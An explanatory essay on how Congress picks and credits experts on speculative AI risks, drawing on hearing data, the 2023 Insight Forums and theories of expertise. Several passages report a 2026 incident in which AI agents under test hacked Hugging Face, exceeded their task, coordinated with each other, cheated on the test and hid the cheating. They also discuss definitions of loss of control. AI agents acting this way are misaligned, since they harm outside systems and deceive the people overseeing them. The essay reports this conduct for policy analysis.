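# Whose expertise legislatures credit when they assess speculative AI risks

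## What does it mean for a legislature to credit an expert on a risk that has not happened?

Legislatures make law on many subjects that few of their members have studied, including artificial intelligence (AI). In *Hearings on the Hill*, a study of how the United States Congress gathers information, Ban, Park and You start from the observation that politicians must legislate on problems that call for scientific or medical knowledge. On AI, legislators seek information from university researchers, executives and engineers at the companies that build the systems, former employees of those companies, and organisations that test the systems from outside, among others. Some of the legislators' questions concern disasters that have not yet happened, and the people they ask disagree.

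Legislators credit a witness when they treat the witness's word as a reason to believe something or to act on it. They seldom say so, which means an observer has to infer it from whom they invite, what they ask, whom they quote and what ends up in their bills.

### How experts reach a committee

Both chambers of Congress divide their work among committees, which hold hearings, normally open to the public, to question witnesses and gather information. *Types of Committee Hearings* (2026), by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, sorts these into legislative, oversight, investigative and confirmation hearings. The types overlap in practice, and the chair has wide latitude in running any of them. A committee doesn't have to write a bill after a hearing, or use the testimony if it does. State legislatures and city councils hold similar hearings, and UK parliamentary select committees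 take written and oral evidence in much the same way.

Witnesses testify in the Senate only by invitation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), staff members look for suitable people and often interview them before the chair sends a formal letter. Committees generally try to cover a range of views, but they may invite witnesses who hold only one. Senators of the minority party can insist on at least one day of witnesses of their own choosing, though they seldom invoke the rule because the two sides usually settle the list informally. The chair remains the gatekeeper, in the words of Ban, Park and You's *How Are Politicians Informed?*

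A witness then submits written testimony and gives an oral statement. The written testimony is due at least a day ahead in most Senate committees, and it can be any length and include evidence and definitions. The oral statement summarizes it, often in about five minutes. Senators then ask questions, and several committees limit each senator to five minutes per witness in the first round. Heitshusen (2017) adds in *Senate Committee Hearings* that committee staff often draft the questions, and that committees rarely put witnesses under oath at legislative hearings but do so more often at investigative ones. Senators can also send written questions afterwards. A transcript or recording goes online, so anyone can later check what a witness claimed.

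Private briefings leave no such record. In September 2026 Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, invited colleagues of both parties to hear Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto; Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT); and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher. *Scoop* (Curi, 2026) reported that Sanders had planned an hour-long briefing, and *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon* (Cirrone, 2026) reported that it took place. The Senate rule that lets the minority party call witnesses applies to hearings, so a senator who convenes a briefing chooses all the speakers.

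A subpoena is an order to appear or to hand over documents, and committees use it when an invitation fails. Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, declined to appear before a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, according to its chairman, Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri. A subcommittee can compel attendance, but committees differ on whether the chair, both party leaders or a majority must approve. Party control also matters. House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions in August 2026 and wanted AI chief executives to testify under oath, but Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* that the decision lay with the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson.

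### Risks with and without a frequency record

A speculative risk is a harm that people argue is possible but that has not yet occurred at the scale they fear, so no frequency record exists for it. Aircraft failures, by contrast, have such a record because airlines log both flights and failures. If an engine type had shut down in flight 20 times in ten million flights, the rate would be two per million, and a committee could compare an engineer's estimate with that figure. Even a record with no failures is useful. If *n* independent flights pass without a failure, the failure rate is, with 95 per cent confidence, below roughly 3/*n*, so three million flights without a failure suggest a rate under one in a million.

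No loss of control over AI has killed many people, but there is no sensible way to count the trials, *n*, in which it could have happened. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, replace one another within months, and each generation differs from the last in exactly the abilities that worry people. A year without a disaster from last year's models is about as much evidence about next year's models as one aircraft's safe year is about a design nobody has built.

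Waiting also does little to sort good estimates from bad ones. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads research at the AI company Anthropic on making models behave as intended, put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade above 10 per cent. Suppose another researcher says 1 per cent, and a senator initially finds 10 per cent and 1 per cent equally believable. If ten years pass without a catastrophe, an outcome with a probability of 0.90 on one view and 0.99 on the other, the senator's confidence in the 10 per cent figure should fall only from 50 per cent to 0.90/(0.90 + 0.99), or about 48 per cent. A catastrophe would distinguish much better between the two estimates, but it would come too late to help the senator.

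The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to produce, describes an "evidence dilemma" that policymakers face. Acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm.

The feared event also needs a definition, and the official ones differ. Loss of control broadly means that AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) compares two definitions. In the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, the risk comes from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report sets a higher bar, requiring that systems operate "outside of anyone's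 control, with no clear path to regaining control". If a company could not reliably shut down a model for two days but then managed it, the incident would arguably meet the European definition but not the report's. Two witnesses who agree on every fact can therefore disagree about whether loss of control has already begun.

A risk can be speculative and still have evidence behind it. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own), the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports the account Chris Painter gave to Hawley's subcommittee. According to Painter, OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. Some 1,200 joined a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and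 roughly 700 took part in the break-in. Painter said the agents had found ways to cheat on the test and then spent days trying to hide it.

Senators gave this incident as their main reason for saying that the issue was no longer hypothetical, and for unauthorised hacking by AI agents they are plainly right. The incident is also good evidence that agents can leave their assigned task, coordinate and conceal their actions, all of which a catastrophic loss of control would probably involve. The larger fear, of mass death, still needs further argument. Even the smaller incidents have no reliable count, and Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that companies may never report many of them.

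### The kinds of witness

Those who speak to legislators about these risks fall into roughly eight kinds.

- **Academic researchers** study AI, or its legal and social effects, at universities. Hinton is one. So is Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University who testified on liability at the September hearing.
- **Company executives** run firms that train frontier models. They know the firm's plans and have a stake in how the law treats it.
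- **Company engineers and researchers**, such as Hubinger, build or study the models from inside.
- **Former company employees** have inside experience that ages from the day they leave. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly.
- **Independent evaluators** are organisations outside the AI companies that test models for dangerous abilities or behaviour. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Rogue AI* (2026), the official page for the September hearing, lists two: Painter, president of Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), and Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of Apollo Research.
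- **Specialists in the threatened field** know what an attacker would have to do and what defenders have in place. For biological weapons that might be a virologist. For critical infrastructure the subcommittee heard Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity firm, who described an AI-assisted attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. It failed because the utility had changed its default passwords.
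- **Generalist forecasters** have a record of accurate probability estimates across many subjects and need no special knowledge of this one. None spoke at the September hearing.
- **Civil-society advocates** press for a policy on behalf of a cause or a group of people.

One person can fit several of these categories. Tegmark is a professor and co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Daniel Kokotajlo, who testified beside Painter and Hobbhahn, used to work on AI forecasting at OpenAI, resigned partly because he had lost confidence in the company, and now heads a small research nonprofit, the AI Futures Project. Studies of hearings usually have to give each witness one label. Ban and colleagues classified the witnesses at 74,082 congressional hearings by organisational affiliation, because affiliation is visible, while ideology and expertise are hard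 to measure. That is sensible for so large a collection, but it would classify Kokotajlo by his nonprofit and leave out his years at OpenAI, which are presumably a large part of why senators wanted to hear from him.

### Signs that lawmakers credit a witness

Invitations to testify are the easiest sign of a legislature's trust in an expert to count, but they are a weak one. A committee may call someone in order to accuse them, as when Hawley wanted Altman to appear and answer for the break-in. The Congressional Research Service notes that committees also sometimes invite celebrities to attract press coverage. Ban and colleagues found that committees turn more often to universities, think tanks and government officials before there is a bill, and more often to unions, trade associations and membership groups once there is one. A professor's absence from a hearing on a bill may therefore have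 more to do with the stage of the legislation than with the committee's view of the professor.

A senator's questions are some evidence of which experts the senator credits, since a senator with five minutes must choose whom to ask. But the senator may be asking out of doubt rather than trust, and a staff member may have written the questions.

A senator who quotes an expert's warning may have been persuaded by it, or may be using it to support a position the senator already held, and the quotation alone doesn't show which. Hawley's letter to Altman in September 2026 referred to the warnings of Coxon and Hubinger, and Sanders pointed to Coxon's resignation post when he invited senators to the briefing. Both men had reasons to welcome those warnings, since Hawley was opening an investigation into OpenAI and Sanders had already proposed legislation to pause AI development. According to Roll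 Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), Hawley then used the September hearing to pitch a forthcoming bill that would make technology firms liable for attacks by their agents. A quotation is better evidence of belief when the senator had earlier taken the opposite view, or when the claim is inconvenient to the senator's party.

The text of a bill is the most consequential sign that a legislature has credited an expert. In September 2023 Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, told a panel that he could go through his AI framework and tie its proposals to specific comments by Altman and other witnesses. Few legislators draw the connection so openly. But a match between a proposal and a comment does not show which came first, and a chair thanking a panel has reason to overstate its influence.

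Inaction is just as hard to interpret. In September 2026, AI company leaders were asking for regulation and meeting what PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described as political intransigence in Washington. Some lawmakers who held back may have disbelieved the warnings, while others may have believed them but thought the proposed remedies were worse.

### Four questions inside "how dangerous is it?"

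That last possibility arises because "how dangerous is it?" contains several questions, and a legislator can trust a witness on one but not another. Kokotajlo's opening statement, which he published as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, covers all of them in about five minutes.

Some expert claims are about what AI systems do now. Kokotajlo said that AI writes almost all the code at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the agents in the July incident knew they were exceeding their task. Investigators could in principle check these claims with tests, logs and inspections, but getting access is difficult. By Kokotajlo's account, OpenAI let METR investigate only one of several incidents and allowed it six days on the premises.

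Kokotajlo gave about a 50 per cent chance that companies will have automated the whole AI research process by the end of 2028. Hobbhahn told the same hearing that it could happen within two years. Nobody can check these forecasts today, but because they have dates, people will eventually be able to score them.

The oral statement called automated AI research "a recipe for disaster" but did not estimate how likely large harm is. Such an estimate starts with a forecast of capabilities, but it also has to account for the chances that the systems pursue goals their makers did not intend, that nobody notices in time, and that nobody manages to stop them. It also depends on what governments do in the meantime, so if a witness says 10 per cent, the committee needs to know whether that assumes new laws.

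Experts also advise legislatures on what should be done. Kokotajlo asked for more transparency and for the leading companies to cut the share of their computing power used for AI research and development from around half to, for example, a tenth. Ohm urged senators to consider strict liability, under which a company pays for certain harms whether or not anyone proves fault. Advice like this draws on law and economics, and knowing how a model works is not enough to judge which trade-offs are worth making.

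Much of the disagreement among senators at the hearing was about this last question. Joni Ernst, a Republican from Iowa, wanted stronger safeguards but opposed a pause because she thought China would not pause. Gary Peters, a Democrat from Michigan, also worried about falling behind. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, doubted that a government that tightly restricts the internet would let rogue agents run loose. All three were arguing about how Beijing would behave, and none of the five witnesses had come as a specialist on China.

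## Who is invited to speak about AI, and whose claims do legislators repeat?

The senators at the September 2026 hearing argued about China with no China specialist among the witnesses. A committee's choice of witnesses limits which of its questions it can get answered. That choice depends on the subject, but also on whether a bill exists, who holds the White House and how much help the committee's staff have. The best evidence on this comes from Ban and colleagues, whose data cover 1960 to 2018, ending just before AI became a regular topic in Congress.

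### What usually decides who testifies

Ban and colleagues took the names and affiliations of 755,540 witnesses from a commercial database of congressional documents. They used lobbying disclosures, donation records and directories to list about a million organisations, and assigned each to one of 18 types, such as corporation or labour union. They then matched the witnesses to the list, partly by computer and partly by hand. Federal officials made up 25 per cent of witnesses, corporations 9 per cent, and think tanks and universities, which share a category, 8 per cent. The shared category makes expertise harder to study, because a chemistry professor and an analyst at a campaigning think tank count as the same kind of witness.

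To estimate what committees get from each type of witness, Ban and colleagues also counted words associated with analysis in House transcripts from 1997 to 2016, on the theory that lawmakers need testable statements about a policy more than anecdotes. Officials and researchers used the highest proportion of such words, and ordinary citizens and religious groups the lowest. The gap between officials and citizens was small, about 32 words in an average testimony of 1,923. The measure also captures only vocabulary, so a witness who speculates in technical language scores as well as one who reports a measurement. This is a serious weakness when the subject is a disaster that has not happened.

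Corporations and researchers both get a larger share of the witness seats before there is a bill. Once a bill exists, panels grow larger and more varied. The September 2026 hearing came before Hawley's bill, and professors and companies would both be well represented at such a hearing even if senators had no special regard for either.

Which party runs the House makes little difference to how many researchers testify. Democratic majorities invite more unions and fewer trade associations, but the share of witnesses from universities and think tanks stays about the same. It matters more whether the House majority belongs to the president's party. When it doesn't, the officials' share of witnesses at legislative hearings falls by 2.6 percentage points, and the researchers' share, which averages 9.3 per cent, rises by 2 points. Ban and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. Officials know a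 great deal, but they work for a president whom the majority opposes, so the chair looks for expertise elsewhere. The effect hardly appears except on subjects that the president stresses in State of the Union speeches, which supports this explanation.

Staff capacity also affects who is invited. Congress once had an Office of Technology Assessment, which wrote studies for committees and helped them find scientists and make sense of conflicting opinions. In 1995 the new Republican majority in the House cut off its funding. Ban and colleagues compared the two House committees that had used the office most with the other committees, before and after the cut. The two committees invited fewer outside scientists after losing their own advisers, though one might have expected them to invite more. The researchers' share of witnesses fell by at least 24 per cent from a base of 7.3 per cent, or roughly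 from one witness in 14 to one in 18.

The estimate rests on only two committees, and House leaders cut committee staff in the same year, so the loss of the office may not explain the whole drop. The loss is still a plausible cause, because finding a good witness on an unfamiliar technology takes someone who knows the field, and a committee without such a person will probably invite people who are already famous.

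### AI hearings since 2017

The most recent figures come from the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the yearly survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). It counted five witnesses at AI-related congressional hearings in 2017 and 18 in 2022. The count rose to 131 in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, and was 102 in 2025. The table gives each sector's share in per cent. The column on party control is not part of Stanford's data.

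| Congress | President's party controls the House? | Academia | Industry | Government | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 115th (2017–18) | Yes | 26 | 13 | 35 | 26 |
| 116th (2019–20) | No | 35 | 19 | 17 | 30 |
| 117th (2021–22) | Yes | 19 | 28 | 25 | 28 |
| 118th (2023–24) | No | 25 | 27 | 15 | 33 |
| 119th (2025 only) | Yes | 15 | 37 | 10 | 38 |

Stanford HAI describes industry as the largest group of witnesses in the latest Congress, but the "other" category is one percentage point larger. Of the 102 witnesses in 2025, about 38 came from industry, 39 were classed as "other", 15 came from academia and 10 from government.

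The "other" category includes civil-society groups and nonprofits, which makes it hard to interpret. Painter and Hobbhahn, the two independent evaluators at the September 2026 hearing, would probably fall under it, as would Kokotajlo, despite his years at OpenAI. The rise in "other" from 26 to 38 per cent could therefore reflect growing interest in evaluators and former company employees, or more think tanks that share the companies' views. "Industry" is similarly broad, since it presumably includes both banks that use AI and companies that train frontier models.

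Congress now hears from more academics than it did in 2017 and 2018, although their share of witnesses has fallen. The percentages for the 115th Congress are consistent with a total of only 23 witnesses over those two years, six of them academics, whereas about 15 academics testified in 2025 alone. The number of witnesses from companies and nonprofits has grown faster. The starting point of the trend is unreliable, because with so few witnesses, one more from a company would have raised industry's share from 13 to 17 per cent.

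The table also fits what Ban and colleagues found about divided government. Academia's share was higher in each of the two Congresses where the president's opponents controlled the House than in the Congress before or after. Government's share fell in both, though it fell further still in the 119th, which the theory doesn't predict. Five data points are weak evidence, since five different numbers in random order would peak in exactly those two places about 13 per cent of the time. The pattern is still a reason not to treat every dip in academia's share as a loss of faith in professors.

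AI hearings look unusual against the long-run record. Corporations, trade associations and farm groups together supplied about 17 per cent of all congressional witnesses between 1960 and 2018, less than half of industry's share at AI hearings in 2025. Federal officials alone supplied 25 per cent over the long run, against 10 per cent for everyone in government at the AI hearings. Stanford HAI suggests that industry's share has risen because private companies now release most frontier models. That explanation is reasonable, and it describes a difficulty for legislators. A committee can ask a public agency's own engineers or pharmacologists about aircraft or medicines, but much of the detailed knowledge about frontier models is held by firms that a new law would regulate.

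But these figures cover every AI-related hearing, and most had little to do with catastrophe. Between 2017 and 2025, 113 witnesses spoke at hearings on general AI governance and 74 at hearings on national security and defence. Others spoke about finance, education or health. None of the 12 subject categories is for loss of control or catastrophic risk. The September 2026 panel was quite different from the average. By Stanford's labels, it probably had one witness from industry (Gaudette, from a cybersecurity firm), one academic (Ohm) and three "others". Nobody on the panel worked for a company that trains frontier models.

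A committee chair rules out many witnesses simply by choosing a hearing's subject. On 3 March 2026 the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing called "Less Hype, More Help". Six months later, Hawley's subcommittee held one called "Rogue AI". Republicans chaired both. A witness with an estimate of the chance of catastrophe would have fit the second hearing but been off topic at the first, however good the estimate. The Hugging Face break-in happened between the two hearings and probably explains some of the difference. But a chair who thinks talk of catastrophe is hype can still keep the question off the committee's agenda, and a count of witnesses would not show it.

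### Forums and briefings outside the committees

In June 2023 Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat who was then Senate majority leader, argued that committee hearings were not enough for a technology moving this fast and promised a series of closed meetings called AI Insight Forums. He and three co-hosts, one Democrat and two Republicans, held nine forums between 13 September and 6 December. *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (Miller, 2023) is a running record of the forums for the news site Tech Policy Press, based on guest lists, statements and interviews with attendees.

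More than 65 senators came to the first forum and heard 22 guests, including Altman, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk. Around 60 per cent of the guests were prominent figures from technology companies. Senators could not ask questions and the press could not attend. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat who was there, called closed sessions for tech giants a "terrible precedent" for making law.

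Later forums were more mixed. After six of them, Miller counted 108 guests, of whom 44 (41 per cent) came from industry, nearly 40 from civil society and 14 (13 per cent) from academia. At ordinary AI hearings in the same Congress, 27 per cent of witnesses came from industry and 25 per cent from academia. Schumer chose the forum format because he considered hearings inadequate, but it gave industry a larger share of the seats and academia about half as large a share, although Miller and Stanford HAI may define these categories slightly differently.

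The eighth forum, on 6 December 2023, was about "doomsday scenarios", and it is the one that bears most directly on speculative risk. The 17 guests were a varied group:

- Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Aleksander Mądry, OpenAI's head of preparedness, worked for companies that train frontier models.
- Four others ran or invested in technology businesses: Andrew Ng of AI Fund, Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Robert Playter of the robot maker Boston Dynamics, and Vijay Balasubramaniyan of the voice-security firm Pindrop.
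- Five worked at universities. They included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Huey-Meei Chang, a specialist on Chinese science and technology at Georgetown.
- Five came from unions, think tanks and other nonprofits, among them Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, who was sceptical of such warnings.
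- Rocco Casagrande chaired Gryphon Scientific, a firm that works on biosecurity.

This panel included a biosecurity specialist, a China specialist, and both believers and sceptics. Besides the four hosts, only two senators attended any part of it, though congressional staff helped to fill the room. Two hours split among 17 people is about seven minutes each, before subtracting the time the senators took up.

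In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, Schumer (2023) deferred to his guests almost entirely on the facts. After listing questions such as whether AI could help someone create a deadly new pathogen, he told the room, "Thankfully, we don't have to answer these questions ourselves". He then asked the guests to stop comparing AI with fire, electricity, nuclear power or bioweapons, and said that in most of its applications AI was not as inherently dangerous as nuclear power or bioengineering. He therefore made his own judgment about the size of the risk before any of the experts had spoken.

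Schumer opened the discussion by giving each guest 30 seconds or less to state their "p(doom)" and "p(hope)" for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that roughly matches people across most intellectual tasks. P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. Bourgon gave a figure in the double digits but told Miller that the exact number mattered little, because one chance in two and one in six were both unacceptable. Omaar declined to give a number and put the risk in the same range as other hypothetical dangers that nobody has shown to be real, such as a particle accelerator creating a black hole. That comparison offers limited reassurance, because physicists could point out that cosmic rays have struck the Earth at higher energies for billions of years without harm, and AI has no such record. Russell rejected the question, arguing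 that the outcome depends on what people decide to do and is not something to forecast like the weather.

Russell also told Miller that the people who put their p(doom) at zero coincided "almost perfectly" with those who had a financial interest, such as employees of AI companies and investors in them. If he was right, this is important evidence for legislators deciding whom to credit. But it is one guest's recollection, he had publicly taken the other side, and there is no public record of the answers to check it against. The cause could also run the other way, since people who see no danger in AI are more likely to invest in it. Some sceptical guests, in turn, raised the possibility that companies like OpenAI were using alarm about AI to get rules that would keep out competitors, though people who were there told Miller that the group quickly dismissed it.

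The public can read written statements from 15 of the 17 guests, listed in *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* from Senator Schumer's office. Chang, the China specialist, is one of the two without a listed statement. In *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, Omaar urged policymakers to stay clear-eyed about grandiose and uncertain claims, and observed that new technologies often prompt people to announce that humanity has lost control of its inventions.

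The senators' own conclusions are much harder to establish. According to the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*, attendees described a clear divide over the extent of the risk, while Schumer told reporters that the panel had taken a calmer approach. Todd Young, an Indiana Republican and one of the hosts, said afterward that there were many gradations between "doomsday" and "not doomsday" and that Congress needed a way to measure them. His remark suggests that he had listened to both camps, though a senator who had not attended could have said the same thing.

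The hosts introduced a bill, the Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act, when they announced the second forum, with eight of the nine still to come. The experts at the eighth forum therefore can't have contributed to that text. The bill covered rewards for people who find software flaws and reports on AI in finance and the military.

At Sanders's private briefing on 16 September 2026, Hinton, Tegmark and Cotra shared an hour, so each could speak for far longer than a guest at the eighth forum. *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm* (Curi, 2026) reports that Sanders told colleagues in the invitation that they would hear from some of the world's leading experts on "the extraordinary dangers that AI poses for humanity". Sanders thus assumed that those dangers existed, whereas Schumer had asked whether they did.

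Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, pointed out that nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak. Excluding them avoided the conflict of interest that had bothered Russell, but it also meant that senators could not ask the companies to respond to the speakers' claims. Of the three speakers, Hinton and Tegmark offered arguments about where AI is heading, while Cotra had investigated the Hugging Face break-in and could report what the agents had done. Her testimony was probably the most useful to senators trying to separate evidence from extrapolation.

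A week later, Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, presented a bill. According to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), it would ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and set up a federal agency to oversee advanced AI. The briefing may not have prompted the bill, since Sanders had already proposed a pause on AI development in August. He had presumably convened the experts to persuade other senators, so a better measure of the briefing's influence is whether any of them changed position. Tegmark told Cirrone that he thinks lawmakers are taking the risks more seriously, but he has an interest in saying so, because he wants a regulator for AI modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines in the United States.

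### Which claims senators repeat

Senators do not necessarily believe the witnesses they hear, and few people have studied what senators do with AI testimony afterwards. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, examined six "Oversight of AI" hearings held in 2023 and 2024 by a Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Blumenthal. The hearings featured 21 witnesses and about 15 hours of testimony. Their subjects included general rules for AI, journalism, election deepfakes and the views of company insiders. A July 2023 panel on general rules included Bengio, Russell and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

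Leach sorted the witnesses by affiliation and grouped passages of their testimony into recurring themes. Three ideas stood out: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop its development, and that American companies' success in AI serves American values. Leach concludes that industry witnesses promoted these ideas and that senators adopted them, often dropping the caveats.

In the clearest example, Altman told the subcommittee in May 2023 that OpenAI's tools might "one day" help with climate change and curing cancer, but that its current systems could not yet do so. Two months later Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses", without the caveat. A senator with a few minutes to speak has little room for someone else's caveats, but leaving them out could do real harm when a committee weighs benefits against risks. In another of Leach's examples,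 though, Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, kept the qualification, speaking of AI's "potential" and of what drug companies "could" do with it.

The order of events is a bigger problem for the claim that senators took their ideas from industry. Leach quotes William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, saying that the AI genie was already out of the bottle, and then quotes Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, using the same image. But Booker spoke at the first hearing, in May 2023, and Dally at the third, in September. Leach also writes that senators took up the theme of American values after industry representatives had laid it out, and offers Chris Coons of Delaware as an example. But Coons also spoke at the first hearing, and the most explicit industry statement Leach quotes, from the head of the company Deep Media, came at the fifth. Senators and executives may well have been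 using phrases already common in Washington.

The study's figures for industry's presence are inconsistent. In the main text, ten of 16 participants are industry representatives, but the appendix lists 21 people. It labels eight of them as technology industry only, three as partly industry, and two as formerly industry. Industry's share of the 21 is therefore between 38 and 62 per cent, depending on whether one counts people with partial or past ties, such as Bengio, whom Leach labels as both academic and industry. The low figure is not far above industry's 27 per cent share of witnesses at all AI hearings in that Congress. The high figure includes former employees who had come to criticise the companies.

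Leach also coded the transcripts alone, so readers can't tell whether a second person would have marked the same passages, and set out specifically to look for framings that the industry dominated. The study gives examples of each theme but doesn't count how often it came up or how many senators disagreed.

The boldest claim about benefits came from an academic, Russell, who estimated the cash value of artificial general intelligence at $14 quadrillion or more. Leach uses this estimate to show how widely witnesses shared the industry's optimism. But Russell had signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems. He described the money as a "huge magnet" pulling people forward, which seems to explain why companies won't stop at least as much as it promotes the technology. Sorting short passages into themes tends to lose this context,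 so a phrase from an argument for one side can appear to support the other.

The study's most important gap is that it doesn't compare industry's influence with that of other witnesses. To show that senators are especially credulous towards companies, a researcher would have to list the qualified claims that every kind of witness made, check which ones senators later repeated, and compare how often the qualifications survived. Perhaps senators drop professors' caveats just as readily. Leach also quotes Blumenthal suggesting that "superhuman AI" might be only a couple of years away, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that industry had reassured him. The study gives good reason to suspect that senators lose caveats when they repeat testimony, but it does not establish that company witnesses benefit from this more than others.

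Blumenthal's response to the pause letter is more revealing than any of the themes, because he accepted the experts' view that the danger was serious but rejected the pause they wanted. At the July 2023 hearing, with two of the letter's signatories, Russell and Bengio, on the panel, he acknowledged that some experts wanted a pause but said, "I don't think it's going to happen". He compared AI to a gold rush with few law enforcers around. Leach attributes this response to the industry's idea of inevitability. It could equally be a forecast about competition and Congress, subjects on which a senator has some expertise of his own, and no general pause followed.

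Schumer did something similar when he opened the eighth forum that December. He recalled the letter, its signatories' fear that nobody adequately understood the risks, and the pause they had asked for. He then invited the guests to consider what guardrails, "if any", Congress should adopt.

The letter had reached Schumer without anyone testifying about it, just as Coxon's and Hubinger's warnings reached Hawley three years later. According to Curi, safety advocates hoped that such warnings from inside the companies would finally push congressional leaders to act. Tallies of witnesses leave out warnings that reach legislators this way. A company researcher whose post spreads widely can reach more senators in a week than a professor who testifies for five minutes to the few members who attend.

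## What makes a witness an expert on a particular question?

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the official record of a July 2023 hearing on rules for AI, shows Blumenthal welcoming Amodei, Bengio and Russell as "three true experts". All three were experts on AI, but the warning that made headlines was about biology. Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023) reported alarm in both parties after Amodei told the subcommittee that AI could help unskilled people develop biological weapons.

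Whether a witness is an expert depends on the question. A person can be among the best in the world at training AI models and know little about growing a virus. Sociologists have developed a theory of what expertise is, and philosophers have asked how an outsider can judge it. Both lines of work help a committee match witnesses to questions, but they are harder to apply when the event a witness is asked about has never happened.

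### Expertise as experience

Collins and Evans (2002), two sociologists at Cardiff University, start their theory of expertise in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* from the fact that politicians usually have to decide about a technology before scientists agree about it. The public may reject a decision left to the best-qualified experts, but if politicians open the decision to everyone, they may never make it.

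For about thirty years before that, sociologists had been showing that scientists do not settle their disputes by experiment alone, and that outsiders sometimes know things scientists have missed. In Collins and Evans's view, this work solved the *problem of legitimacy* by explaining why qualified experts should not make public decisions alone. But it left a *problem of extension*, because nobody had worked out how far participation should widen. Without some limit, there is no reason to prefer a virologist's opinion about a virus to anyone else's.

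Collins and Evans argue that expertise depends on experience. Only a few scientists, perhaps a dozen, work directly on any one specialised dispute. They have the same kinds of certificates as their colleagues, but they have also done the relevant experiments or worked with the relevant theories. It follows that people without certificates can be experts if they have the right experience, and that scientists who speak outside their own specialism are, for practical purposes, members of the public.

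Experience can give people different kinds of expertise. Someone with *contributory expertise* can do the work of a field competently. Someone with *interactional expertise* can follow the reasoning of people who do the work and discuss it with them, but can't do it. Collins and Evans recognised this in their own profession, where sociologists who study physicists learn to talk physics without running experiments. *Referred expertise* is experience gained in one field and applied to another. The name comes from referred pain, such as a sore leg caused by a back injury. The manager of a huge physics project may be unable to build its detectors, but one who has done similar work in a related science knows what building them involves.

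Referred expertise is valuable for running projects, but Collins and Evans think the public has often overrated it, especially in the 1950s, when scientists could speak with authority on subjects far from their own. They also observe that the people surest about a scientific result tend to be scientists one step removed from it, who hear the conclusion but not the arguments that came before it. A committee that wants a confident witness could easily choose one of these scientists.

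Collins and Evans's main illustration is a case studied by Brian Wynne, a sociologist at Lancaster University. Fallout from the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986 contaminated the fells (upland pastures) of Cumbria in north-west England, and government scientists had to work out how to treat the sheep grazing there. The farmers had no scientific qualifications, but they knew how their sheep behaved and how rainwater moved across the fells, and they had farmed for decades near the Windscale-Sellafield nuclear plant. Collins and Evans judged that the farmers had more contributory expertise than the government's scientists in some respects, but the scientists were reluctant to take the farmers' advice.

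Collins and Evans draw a narrower lesson from the case than the many readers who took it as proof that the public at large has scientific expertise. They see the farmers as a small group of specialists without certificates, whose knowledge the scientists should have added to their own. This required only one side to learn the other's language. The scientists could have learned enough about hill farming to understand what the farmers were telling them, or an intermediary such as a Greenpeace scientist could have translated. In San Francisco, AIDS activists gained a voice in treatment research only after they had learned the language of the science.

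The farmers also deserved a hearing because they owned the sheep, and Collins and Evans use a thought experiment to distinguish ownership from expertise. Suppose a group of London financiers had bought the farms just before the accident and kept the farmers on as managers. The financiers would have gained much of the owners' right to a say while knowing nothing about sheep. An owner's interest, unlike a skill, can also be represented by someone else, such as a lawyer.

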